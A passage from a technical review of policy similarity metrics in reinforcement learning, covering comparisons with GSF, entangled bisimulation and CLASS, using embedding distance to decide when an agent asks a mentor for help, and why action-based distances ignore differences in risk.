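*Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2021), a second paper with the same lead author, gives a more specific reason why comparing actions can fail. It compares trajectories from two levels of Climber, a Procgen game. The games' internal states and expected future rewards were nearly identical along the two trajectories, but the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities averaged 0.44 per step. If that continued indefinitely, the PSM distance would be 4.4 with γ = 0.9, more than twice the largest distance between any two states in the jumping task.

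Procgen policies often spread their probability over many of the 15 available actions, and a level can have several quite different near-optimal policies. A consistent rule for breaking ties solves this problem in the jumping task, but applying such a rule in Procgen requires knowing which actions are equally good, and a policy's action probabilities don't reliably show that.

Their alternative, generalized similarity functions (GSF), lets the designer choose which aspect of the future to compare. It works as follows:

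1. Choose a signal, such as the reward, the observations visited or the actions taken.
2. For each training level, learn to predict the discounted sum of that signal from each observation onwards.
3. Rank the observations in each level by this prediction and divide them into bins of equal size (seven in the main experiments).
4. Train the network to give similar vectors to observations in the same bin, whichever level they come from.

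Ranking within each level removes differences in scale. In the earlier example of two environments with the same solution, *x*₀ and *y*₀ each have the highest value in their own environment, so GSF would match them correctly even though one environment gives three times as much reward.

But GSF with rewards can still group the wrong states. In the jumping task, it would match agents by column, as π\*-bisimulation does. Dividing a trajectory of 57 states into seven bins would also put about eight consecutive states in each bin, so the take-off point would usually share a bin with the state one step before it.

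Mazoure and colleagues tested GSF on an offline version of Procgen, in which the agent learns only from recorded play. The baseline was conservative Q-learning, which avoids overrating actions that are rare in the recordings. Averaged over five runs, PSEs beat the baseline in 7 of the 16 games, while GSF with rewards beat the baseline in 11 and PSEs in 12. Its biggest advantage over PSEs was in Climber, the game used in the example.

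PSEs did much better here than in the online comparison, though these results also come from a paper that proposes a competitor. In 14 of the 16 games, PSEs also beat a stricter method that counts two observations as similar only if the next few actions are identical. Some tolerance for partial agreement therefore seems to help, although the methods differ in other ways too. Mazoure and colleagues' GSF results varied more when they used actions as the signal than when they used rewards or observations.

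### Sharing the random numbers

When outcomes depend on chance, an agent that samples two futures independently can measure a positive distance between a state and itself, as happened with the sampled traffic lights. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (Bertran, Talbott and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using the same random numbers for both states.

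For the traffic lights, the method draws one number between 0 and 1 and turns each light green if the number is below that light's probability. If both probabilities are 0.5, the lights always match and the distance is 0. If they are 0.7 and 0.5, the lights differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.7, so the average distance is 0.2. Both answers equal the exact Wasserstein distance. In more complicated cases the method can overestimate it, but a state is always at distance zero from itself. The agent samples next states from a learned transition model, so the accuracy of the distances depends on the accuracy of that model.

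Bertran and colleagues tested this on six simulated robot tasks with moving backgrounds and a moving camera. They trained with two background videos, tested with 30 others, and averaged over five runs. They also reimplemented PSEs in their own architecture, training the network to match distances instead of using the contrastive loss. All the methods in the table include DrQ's random cropping.

| Task | DrQ | With PSEs | Entangled, actions | Entangled, rewards |
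|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 311 | 563 | 683 | 735 |
| Cartpole | 229 | 248 | 280 | 270 |
| Cheetah | 145 | 161 | 175 | 146 |
| Finger | 293 | 348 | 354 | 487 |
| Reacher | 613 | 680 | 666 | 574 |
| Walker | 142 | 379 | 364 | 472 |

PSEs improved on DrQ in every task, so the original gain on walker-walk wasn't due to chance or to one particular implementation. The improvement was large in the ball-in-cup and walker tasks and between 8% and 19% in the other four. Sharing random numbers improved on PSEs in four of the six tasks, though several of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

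An existing reward-based method that samples actions independently did worse than PSEs in all six tasks. But when both kinds of distance used shared random numbers, comparing actions did better in three tasks and comparing rewards did better in the other three. The earlier advantage of actions may therefore have come mostly from sampling error in the reward-based method. As in the 2021 background tests, either distance can pair states that show the same pose in front of different pictures.

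PSEs gave no benefit in a driving simulator, where the agent had to travel along a motorway among 20 other vehicles. The plain agent scored 168 and the agent with PSEs scored 158, and none of the other metrics helped either. Earlier work had reported a gain from a reward-based metric in this simulator. Bertran and colleagues found that small changes to the network removed that gain, and they suggest the metric had been compensating for an unsuitable architecture.

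### Learning from demonstrated actions

In *CLASS* (Contrastive Learning via Action Sequence Supervision), Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to robots that learn from human demonstrations. The usual method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. They argue that this method overfits when the demonstrations vary in camera position or object colour. They first train the image encoder to give similar vectors to images that precede similar actions.

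For each recorded moment, *CLASS* takes the next 16 actions and compares them with the 16 that follow other moments. The comparison uses dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of the two sequences to align them as closely as possible:

$$\mathrm{DTW}(A,B) = \min_{M} \sum_{(p,q) \in M} \|a_p - b_q\|_2$$

Here *M* is an alignment that pairs each action in one sequence with one or more in the other. It must keep the actions in order, pair the two sequences' first actions, and pair their last actions.

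The closest 1% to 2.5% of pairs, depending on the task, become positives. Each gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and closer pairs get larger weights. For an image *i*, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{\sum_j w_{ij} \log p_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

where *p*ᵢⱼ is image *j*'s share of the total similarity to image *i* in the training batch. A PSE has one positive match per state and pushes the other states away with different strengths. *CLASS* has many positives of different strengths and gives no weight to the rest. When Lee and colleagues gave all the positives equal weight, success on their test task dropped significantly.

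They then used the encoder in two ways. First, they added a diffusion policy, a network that produces a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, and trained it on the demonstrations. Second, they used the encoder's output and the robot's own position to find the 64 recorded moments nearest to the current one, and averaged their actions. This second method is close to the copying scheme in Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, so it tests fairly directly whether the encoder finds useful neighbours.

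The table shows success rates, in percent, averaged over five simulated tasks. Of the baselines, it includes only the one with the best averages, a network trained to treat video frames close together in time as similar.

| Method | Fixed camera and colours | Moving camera or random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, best baseline | 96 | 57 |
| Diffusion policy, *CLASS* | 97 | 85 |
| Copying neighbours, best baseline | 38 | 20 |
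| Copying neighbours, *CLASS* | 92 | 74 |

*CLASS* makes a large difference with a diffusion policy when the appearance varies, but almost none when it is constant. With copying, it helps in both cases. Each underlying figure is the best of ten evaluations during training, which inflates the results for every method in the table.

Lee and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on three tasks, moving the camera after each demonstration. With *CLASS*, the diffusion policy stacked one cube on another in 60% of trials, hung up a mug in 65% and put bread in a toaster in 55%. With an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs instead, the rates were 10%, 0% and 5%. There were 20 trials per task, and the comparison did not include the strongest baseline from the simulations.

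Simpler changes can provide some of the same benefit. In one simulated task with a moving camera, adding a second camera on the robot's wrist raised behaviour cloning from 21% to 66% and *CLASS* from 68% to 90%. In the task with random colours, altering the colours during training raised behaviour cloning from 53% to 78% and *CLASS* from 72% to 90%. *CLASS* still did better in both tasks, but by a smaller margin.

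### What changes when the actions are warped

*CLASS* measures something different from the PSM.

| | PSM | *CLASS* |
|---|---|---|
| Actions compared | those of the optimal policy | those in the demonstrations |
| How far ahead | indefinitely | 16 steps |
| Later actions | count for less | count as much as early ones |
| Timing | step by step | stretched to fit |

Using demonstrations removes the need for an optimal policy, but a bad demonstration produces bad matches. Lee and colleagues had skilled demonstrators and left noisy or suboptimal demonstrations to future work.

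The fixed window allows partial matches. In the earlier example with two obstacles, PSE training would treat two states as a mismatch because their actions differ 30 steps later. *CLASS* would treat them as a perfect match because its 16-step window ends before that difference. The agent can then look for a new match before it reaches the second obstacle. However, *CLASS* can't distinguish states whose actions differ only after the window ends.

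Time warping is useful because people perform the same movement at different speeds. Lee and colleagues tested it against comparing the sequences step by step in only one task, where time warping worked better. This is their closest comparison with the PSM, since they didn't include PSEs among their baselines.

In the jumping task, however, warping would remove information that the agent needs. Suppose one agent should jump after three steps to the right and another after five, and both should then keep going right. Warping matches the first agent's three steps with the second agent's five, the jump with the jump, and the later steps with one another. The actions in each pair are identical, so the warped distance is 0, while the PSM distance is 1.32 with γ = 0.9. If the second agent copied the first one's sequence, it would jump two pixels early and hit the obstacle.

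An agent that chose one action at a time might still work despite this, because warping has to pair the first action of one sequence with the first action of the other. The distance therefore still separates a state that calls for *jump* now from one that calls for *right* now. But the robots trained with *CLASS* carry out 12 or 16 actions before they choose new ones. A jumping agent built this way would have to put the jump at the right place in the sequence, and the distance does not train the encoder to preserve that information.

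For the robots themselves, the danger is smaller because their actions are target positions. A slow and a fast demonstrator guide the gripper through the same places, and stretching the sequence doesn't change those places. But using target positions also limits which situations can match. If a cube is 10 cm further to the left, all the target positions for grasping it shift too, so *CLASS* treats this as a different behaviour. The PSM matches jumping tasks with different obstacle positions because *right* means the same thing anywhere on the screen. It would lose those matches too if the actions were target columns.

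*CLASS*, then, mainly learns to ignore camera position and colour, and even this depends on the range it saw in training. The simulated tests drew new camera paths and colours from the same ranges as the training data. On the real robot, performance fell significantly when Lee and colleagues put the camera outside the region used for the demonstrations. The required movements were the same, but the encoder could no longer reliably recognise when they were needed.

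## Can distance in the embedding tell an agent that a state is unfamiliar?

The robots trained with *CLASS* did worse when the camera left the region used for the demonstrations. Ideally, an agent in that position would notice that the scene is unfamiliar and ask for help. With a PSE, it could measure how far the new state's vector is from those of the training states:

$$u(x) = \min_{y \in \mathcal{D}} \|\bar z_\theta(x) - \bar z_\theta(y)\|_2$$

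Here 𝒟 is a stored set of training states, and the bar marks a vector scaled to length 1. Low values of the familiarity score *u*(*x*) mean that the state is familiar. Under the deference rule, the agent asks the mentor when *u*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ and acts otherwise.

Nobody seems to have tried this proposal, as a limited search found no study that uses a PSM or a PSE to detect novelty. Related work, such as *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), instead uses distances between behaviours to train an encoder.

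### Why it might save requests

Most novelty detectors flag inputs that differ from the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that such differences don't always make a policy fail. In the jumping task, a detector that compared pixels would make the agent ask for help at every new floor height, including those it can handle. If a PSE has learned to ignore floor height, the novelty score stays low at those heights, and the agent can save its requests to the mentor for other states.

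*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for novelty in the output of the policy's encoder. A predictor network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on a few successful runs, and a large error marks a new observation as unusual. The paper argues that anomalies in the encoder's output are a better sign of failure than anomalies in raw observations, because the policy bases its actions on that output. A PSE is tied more closely to behaviour, since its training explicitly pulls together states that call for the same actions.

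The threshold has to be set using data from outside the training tasks, because every stored state is at distance zero from itself. A method from Danesh and colleagues could help. They train a weakened novice on fewer tasks, use the full novice as its expert, and choose the rule for asking for help that works best for this pair on the training tasks. A jumping agent could do the same by training a weakened novice on nine of its 18 tasks. But the weakened and full networks would probably have different scales of distance, so a percentile would carry over better than a raw threshold.

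### Two kinds of merging

Computing the exact PSM to a new state requires knowing the optimal policy there, so the agent has to rely on the encoder's estimate. Comparing that estimate with the exact distance gives four cases.

| Nearest training state | Embeddings close | Embeddings far apart |
|---|---|---|
| calls for the same actions | the agent acts, as intended | the agent asks, perhaps needlessly |
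| calls for different actions | the agent acts, perhaps wrongly | the agent asks, as it should |

The method is meant to merge states in the top left cell. The bottom left cell is feature collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly the same vector to inputs that differ in a way that matters. Both cases produce a low score, so the agent can't distinguish them using the score alone.

Collapse is hard to notice in the network that Agarwal and colleagues use, because the policy and the embedding both start from the same image features. If the encoder gives a new state the same features as a training state, the agent copies the training state's action and measures a distance of zero between the two states. The new state therefore seems familiar, and the agent doesn't ask for help even when the copied action is wrong.

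In the coloured jumping task, for example, random convolution hides colour, so a screen with a red obstacle can get the same embedding as one with a green obstacle, even though the exact PSM separates them. The agent would then run into the red obstacle without asking.

### A coin that the features left out

Evidence of missing features comes from a game where an agent can ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right. They then tested it on levels with the coin in other places, where it usually ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the expert that the first could ask for help.

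They tried two triggers based on anomalies, one in the raw image and one in the agent's own features. Both used Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to map ordinary inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. The feature trigger worked better than the image trigger, but neither beat asking at random moments with a fixed probability. The feature trigger's requests also did not correlate with the coin's appearance.

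To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules for when to ask for help, this time directly on the test levels, which a deployed agent couldn't do. With the rule that used the raw image, the agent asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. With the rule that used only the agent's features, it asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. This second rule had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where the coin often was. It still did far better than asking at random, so the features were useful, but they apparently didn't represent the coin at all.

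A PSE trained on the original levels probably wouldn't represent the coin's position either. The position never changed there, so an encoder could match states by their best actions without detecting the coin. On the test levels, an exact PSM would separate a state with a coin just ahead from one without, because their best actions differ, but the embedding can't be expected to learn this distinction when it made no difference in any training task.

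### Does a PSM satisfy the mentor assumption?

In the theory of asking for help, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as safe in nearby states. In their guarantee, an ordinary learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking for help in unfamiliar states limits the harm from each mistake to *L* times the distance threshold. The second limit depends on local generalization, which therefore keeps a single mistake from being disastrous.

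A PSM would make the assumption true by construction. This argument doesn't come from Plaut and colleagues, but it is short. Compute the metric from the mentor's policy, and suppose that the mentor always picks one action in each state. If the mentor picks the same action in *x* and *y*, borrowing it changes nothing, so the loss of safety is 0. If the actions differ, DIST is 1 and the PSM is at least 1. The loss of safety is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. In both cases,

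$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(y))| \le d^*(x,y)$$

and local generalization holds with *L* = 1, whatever the dangers of the environment are.

In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues consider an environment in which every action except the mentor's is catastrophic. They prove that without local generalization, an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe there, even if the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. With the PSM, local generalization holds even in this environment, which seems too good to be true.

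The drawback is that the distance can also reveal the right action. Plaut and colleagues argue that their agent only has to detect unfamiliar states, which is more tractable than constructing a full encoding. But if an exact PSM gives a distance below 1 between the current state and a stored state where the mentor chose the proposed action, then the mentor would choose it here too. The agent could propose each action in turn and find the right one without asking, provided the stored states include a close enough match.

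With such a distance, an agent would rarely need to ask for help. When γ = 0.99, states in the jumping tasks that don't match exactly are at least 0.57 apart by the earlier calculation. An agent could start with no stored states, ask for the right action whenever the nearest stored state is more than 0.5 away, and otherwise copy that state's action. It would ask at most once for each number of steps before the jump and once for the states past the obstacle. That is fewer than 60 requests for the 16,302 states on the optimal trajectories of all 286 tasks. However, computing the distances requires solving the tasks first.

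Using a learned embedding doesn't require knowing the right action in advance, but it loses the guarantee. Suppose the encoder places two states 0.01 apart, and the mentor's action in one is certain to be fatal in the other. *L* must then be at least 100 for the inequality to hold, which makes the limit on the harm from mistakes 100 times weaker. If the encoder merges the two states completely, no value of *L* is large enough. Pixel distance avoids this last problem for a finite set of different images, because the distance between any two of them is above zero.

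### Would the policy's own uncertainty be enough?

An agent could skip the embedding and ask for help whenever its policy is unsure what to do. The usual measure of this is entropy,

$$H(\pi(x)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

which is 0 when the policy always picks one action and highest when it picks all actions equally often. Training should lower the entropy in states that the agent has seen, so high entropy may indicate a new one.

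In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested this in CoinRun. They trained 40 agents on four levels each and kept the eight that reached the maximum score. For each agent, they measured how well entropy separated states in the training levels from states in new ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen new state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

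With the fully trained policies, the median AUC was only 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 to 0.69 of three standard novelty detectors. Policies saved after the first training update did better, at 0.74. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the screen and later comes to rely on those that help it score, which may be less useful for detecting novelty. This would be a concern for PSEs too, because their training also favours features that affect actions. But a policy has hardly learned to play after one update, so its entropy can't be measuring confidence gained from learning to play well.

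These tests also count every state in a new level as something to detect. An agent that plays a new level well should be confident there, but its confidence lowers the AUC. Sedlmeier and colleagues say it would be extremely valuable to distinguish states seen in training, new states to which the policy generalizes, and states where it can't generalize. A familiarity score based on actions is an attempt to separate the last two.

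Other results for uncertainty are also discouraging. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) compares policy entropy with a novelty score from a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. Entropy barely changed with the novelty score at any stage of training. In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues used entropy and four other measures of the policy's uncertainty to decide when the agent should ask for help. With each measure, the agent did better than if it never asked but worse than if it asked at random, because it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

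A threshold that would trigger requests in 20% of steps on the training levels also triggered them in about 20% of steps on the test levels, and other percentages matched in the same way. So although the coin had moved, the agent's uncertainty had hardly risen overall.

Unfamiliar states in the jumping task would probably be hard to detect from entropy as well. Each training trajectory contains a single *jump* among 57 states, so a policy can learn to give *right* a very high probability almost everywhere. If it fails to recognise a take-off point, it may choose *right* with near-zero entropy and move the agent into the obstacle.

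*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a different trigger that needs no access to the policy's internals. A general-purpose reward model estimates how far the robot has progressed with its task, and these estimates determine when a human should step in. The same settings worked across eight simulated and real tasks, and the method detected failures with a better balance of accuracy and speed than existing monitors. It suits tasks that go wrong gradually, but a jumping agent makes steady progress until it crashes, so its progress gives little warning.

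### Distances used for exploration

Researchers have also used distances of this kind to measure novelty and reward an agent for exploring. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a distance that compares predicted rewards and next states. The method averages these over a batch of experience to make an "anchor", measures how far each state is from it, and rewards the agent for moving further away. Liang and colleagues report better exploration than recent alternatives in simulated robot-arm tasks and mazes.

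If every reward so far has been zero, a reward-based distance is zero between all states, so nothing counts as new. The PSM has the same weakness wherever the best action never changes. Liang and colleagues first had to prevent this collapse, which they did by comparing random draws from a reward predictor that always keeps some uncertainty. If the predictor's standard deviation is σ, two independent draws for the same state differ by about 1.13σ on average.

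Neither device would work well for deciding when to ask for help. The random draws put a state at a positive distance from itself, which a threshold would have to allow for. The anchor causes a worse problem. If the familiar states form two separate clusters, their average lies between them, and a completely new state there would look familiar. Measuring the distance to the nearest training state avoids this.

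Nearest-neighbour methods also have problems. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tested a nearest-neighbour bonus in an embedding trained to infer which action the agent took between two observations. The bonus did considerably worse than one that rescales each feature by how much it usually varies, possibly because an irrelevant feature with large values can dominate Euclidean distance. Scaling a PSE vector to length 1 doesn't prevent this, so a familiarity score may need the same per-feature rescaling.

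### A test on the narrow grid

The jumping task's narrow grid would allow a direct test, since agents with augmentation and PSEs failed nearly half of its 268 test tasks. The test would check whether states in the failed tasks lie further from the training states in the embedding than states in the solved tasks do.

The exact PSM puts the important states in both groups at distance zero from training states, so the score can predict failure only if the encoder's mistakes move states away from training states in the embedding. This would happen if the encoder placed unrecognised screens in the gaps between familiar clusters, but not if it placed them in the wrong cluster.

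For a fair comparison, each task should contribute the same states, such as the take-off point and the few steps before it. Otherwise, an agent that crashes early would have fewer chances to record a high score. Experimenters know the right action in every state of this game, so they could also check whether the nearest training state is the same number of steps from its jump, to see how many failures come from feature collapse.

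The AUC is a suitable first measure. It is the proportion of pairs of one failed and one solved task in which the failed task has the larger distance. There are about 17,900 such pairs per trained network. Each network needs its own AUC, because distances from different networks aren't comparable.

A high AUC wouldn't be enough, however. The solved tasks are close to the training tasks on the grid, so any score that increases with distance from training would do fairly well, including one based on pixels. The embedding has to rank failures above successes among tasks equally far from the training tasks, because otherwise a simpler detector would be enough.

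The second measure, which Trinh and colleagues used in CoinRun, is how success varies with the share of decisions the agent hands over. Suppose the agent can hand a quarter of the tasks to a mentor who always succeeds. Choosing them at random would raise success from 52% to 64%, while choosing them with a perfect score would raise it to 77%. Averaged over all possible shares, success would be 76% with random choices and 89% with a perfect score, so results have to be judged within that fairly narrow range.

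The agent could also decide at each step whether to ask for help. In many tasks, a single request at the take-off point would be enough, and that request would take up less than 2% of the steps. An agent that asks at random in 10% of steps would ask at that point only a tenth of the time. Random asking is therefore a much weaker baseline than in CoinRun, where expert help at almost any early point could lead the agent to the coin.

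The coloured version would be a useful second test, with agents trained with both augmentation and PSEs. If their distances are small on the red tasks they fail, the score does not detect the failures that augmentation causes by hiding colour.

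## What does the distance miss when the same actions carry different risks?

In a made-up example, a robot has to walk ten steps straight ahead, once across a wide floor and once across a narrow bridge. On the floor, a step to the side carries a tiny penalty, just large enough to make *forward* the best action. On the bridge, a step to the side means a fall, which carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. The optimal policy goes forward at every step in both places, so the PSM distance between matching states is 0.

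If the robot has a 1% chance of a wrong step at each of the ten steps, it crosses the bridge without an error with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. It falls in the other 9.6% or so of crossings, for an expected loss of about 9.6. On the floor, the expected loss is practically 0. If the penalty for a fall were 1,000, the expected loss on the bridge would be about 96, but the distance would still be 0, because rewards affect the metric only through the choice of best action. This suits finding an action to copy, which is what Agarwal and colleagues designed the metric for, but it is a weakness if the agent also uses the distance to decide how careful to be.

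### Lost reward is disagreement times stakes

The stakes in a state are the gap between its best and its worst action value:

$$S(x) = \max_a Q^*(x,a) - \min_a Q^*(x,a)$$

An agent that takes one wrong action in *x* and acts optimally afterwards can lose at most *S*(*x*), which is 100 on the bridge and about 0 on the floor.

An agent may err more than once, and the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, deals with this by charging for each action separately. Let *V*\*(*x*) be the value of the best action in *x*, and *J*(π) the expected return of policy π. Then

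$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(V^*(x_t) - Q^*(x_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the agent meets when it follows π. To see why, replace each *Q*\*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) by the reward at that step plus γ times the expected *V*\* of the next state. Every *V*\* after the first then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the value of the starting state minus the rewards that the agent earned.

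In each state, the agent's average shortfall comes from moving some probability away from the best action. The amount moved is the total variation distance between the two policies, and each unit moved loses at most *S*(*x*). So

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(x_t), \pi^*(x_t)\big)\, S(x_t)\Big]$$

*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) uses the same argument for language models that revise a program over several turns. It assumes that one bad action reduces the total reward by at most 1, so its limit on the loss depends only on disagreement. That assumption doesn't hold on the bridge. Each step there contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1, multiplied by the probability that the robot hasn't already fallen. Without discounting, the ten terms are 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, which add up to the same 9.6 as before.

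Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how much copied actions disagree with optimal ones. At γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 limits the discounted disagreement to 0.19. Multiplying this by the maximum stakes gives a limit on the loss from copying. That limit is 0.19 if the maximum is 1 and 19 if it is 100, but the distance doesn't indicate which limit applies.

The loss can be much smaller than the limit. In a deterministic environment where each state has a single best action, a distance of 0.01 means the first disagreement is at least 44 steps away. A fall that far away with a penalty of 100 has a discounted penalty of about 1.

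Research on imitation learning calls much the same quantity recoverability. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) bounds lost reward by a recoverability constant μ times the learner's disagreement with the expert. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three small environments in which one state has no penalty and every other state has a penalty of 1 per step. After a mistake, the agent can return to the penalty-free state in one step in the first environment and in *k* steps in the second, but it can never return in the third.

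Two tasks can require the same actions but very different levels of reliability. For example, a learner with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps has an expected total loss of 1 if each error adds 1 to the loss. If the first error adds 1 at that step and at every remaining one, the expected total is about 37. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) concludes that where mistakes can't be undone, the learner's error rate has to shrink in proportion to the length of the task to keep its loss as low as in a task where they can.

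With continuous actions, the harm from an error depends on how steeply the value falls as the action moves away from the best one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) applies the lemma to cases where the expected loss changes by at most *L* per unit of change in the action. The lost reward is then at most *L* times the summed error in the actions. The PSM would count a robot's 30 cm sideways drift the same on a wide floor as on a bridge 50 cm across. But at the edge of the bridge, the loss jumps from 0 to 100, so no finite *L* satisfies the condition there.

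### Action probabilities don't show the stakes

Two papers use the entropy of an agent's policy to judge how much is at stake in a state, but they interpret it in opposite ways. *CARL* (2025), a training method for agents that work through long tasks, treats a state as critical when the policy spreads its probability over several actions, by analogy with people, who hesitate over decisions that matter. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) treats a state as critical when the policy strongly prefers one action.

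Neither works here. The optimal policy goes forward with certainty on both the floor and the bridge, so its entropy is 0 in both. Any other calculation from the action probabilities alone would give the same answer for both. The two states differ in their action values. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* found action values more reliable than the policy for picking out critical states, because a policy can learn to keep its entropy high by exploiting quirks of the environment.

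Even with exact action values, high stakes don't always mean that a state is dangerous. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road. The state looks harmless, but the stakes are high because a sudden turn of the wheel could put the car into a wall. Many ordinary states have some terrible action available. The paper suggests giving more weight to plausible actions. The performance-difference lemma does this by weighting the loss from each action by how often the agent takes it. On the bridge, where the stakes are 100, a robot with a 1% error rate loses an average of 1 per step.

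The stakes can also be low in a terrible situation. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) points out that all actions may have similar values when a collision is imminent. Suppose the robot has one step left on the bridge and even a correct step slips 99% of the time. *Forward* is then worth −99 and a step to the side −100, so the stakes are only 1. That number is useful for deciding whether a mentor's choice between these two actions could help, but it is a poor measure of how much trouble the robot is in.

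### When a correct step can slip

The distance between floor and bridge is no longer clearly 0 once correct steps can fail. Suppose that even a correct step on the bridge slips 1% of the time, and that the bridge goes on forever. Let *D* be the distance between a bridge state and a floor state, and *F* the distance between a fallen robot and one still walking on the floor. The present actions agree, so the recursion gives

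$$D = \gamma\,(0.99\,D + 0.01\,F)$$

The definition doesn't determine *F*, because a fallen robot has no action to compare. The rule that two terminal states differ by zero doesn't apply, because only one episode has ended. If the difference between the fallen state and a live one is 0 at each step, *F* and *D* are both 0. If it is 1, *F* is 10 and *D* is about 0.83 with γ = 0.9. For a bridge of ten steps with solid ground beyond it, *D* is about 0.57.

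The published code keeps a finished trajectory at its last state, so the distance would depend on which action it recorded there. If that action was *forward*, the fallen robot's action would match the walking robot's indefinitely. The code also follows only one trajectory from each environment. About 90% of ten-step crossings contain no fall, and these would give a distance of 0 under either convention.

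A distance of 0.83 wouldn't measure the danger. It depends on how likely the episode is to end early, whether or not that ending is harmful. It would be the same if the robot slipped onto a mattress and the episode ended with no penalty, or if the fall carried a penalty of 1,000.

### Dangers far ahead

Discounting reduces the effect of differences far in the future. Suppose two states call for the same actions, except that one requires a jump 50 steps from now. With γ = 0.9, the distance between them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.61. At β = 0.01, the contrastive loss would give the pair a similarity of 0.60 for γ = 0.9 and practically 0 for γ = 0.99.

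A metric with a shorter horizon than the agent's task can understate the possible loss. Suppose the task's discount factor is 0.99 but the metric's is 0.9, and no stored state has a jump ahead. The agent copies *forward* all the way and misses a jump 50 steps away that matters as much as the bridge, so it loses 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61. If we multiplied the distance by the theorem's factor of 19 and by stakes of 100, we would expect a loss of at most 10. The combined bound is valid only if the metric's discount factor is at least as large as the task's.

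Raising the metric's discount factor lets the distance reflect dangers further in the future, but it also weakens the guarantee. At γ = 0.99, the theorem's factor is 199, so with stakes of 100, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 199.

### What an exact zero still guarantees

When the distance between two states is exactly zero, copying the actions from one to the other is still optimal, however high the stakes are. If a robot knows that its bridge state is at distance zero from a floor state, and it carries out every copied action correctly, it should cross the bridge just as it crossed the floor.

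But a real agent can only estimate the distance. If its encoder matches 1% of states to a training state with a different best action, the agent loses as much as it did from the wrong steps above, practically nothing on the floor and 9.6 on the bridge. A threshold on the familiarity score can limit how often the agent acts on a bad match, but not how much harm each bad match does. The agent may also find the right action but fail to carry it out because a motor jerks or a foot lands badly.

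High stakes also make precautions worthwhile, and the metric may not show when an agent needs them. Suppose the bridge has a handrail, and holding it for the whole crossing prevents every fall but lowers the total reward by 1. If correct steps never slip, an optimal robot doesn't need the rail, so the distance between the bridge and the floor stays at 0. A robot with a 1% error rate should still hold the rail, because it gives up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 9.6. If correct steps can slip, the optimal robot also holds the rail, and the PSM separates the bridge from the floor because the actions differ.

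The distance therefore reflects a danger when that danger changes what a flawless agent would do. A flawless agent never needs the precaution of asking a mentor for help, so the optimal policy behind the metric would not ask on the bridge or anywhere else. As a result, the distance can't show that a fallible agent should ask in one place and not the other.

In the jumping task, the learned embeddings (PSEs) did separate states by risk. The two-dimensional plots by Agarwal and colleagues show one group of states before the jump, where a single wrong action leads to failure, and another after it, where the agent's actions no longer affect the outcome.

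The optimal return would not have separated these groups. In this version of the game, the agent earns 1 per step and a bonus of 100 for reaching the right edge. At γ = 0.99, the reward for each step happens to offset the discounting of the bonus exactly, so the optimal return is 100 from every state on the path. The stakes are close to 100 just before the jump, when a mistake means losing the bonus, and 0 afterwards.

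However, the separation comes from the actions. Before the jump, the agent still has a *jump* ahead of it, and afterward the best action is always *right*. If the agent lost only one point for touching the obstacle and the best actions stayed the same, little would be at risk before the jump, but the PSM would be unchanged and training should produce the same two groups. In the jumping task, the dangerous states are also the ones with an unusual action ahead. On the bridge, the robot only has to keep going forward, so its actions don't indicate the danger.

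### The robot that missed the mug

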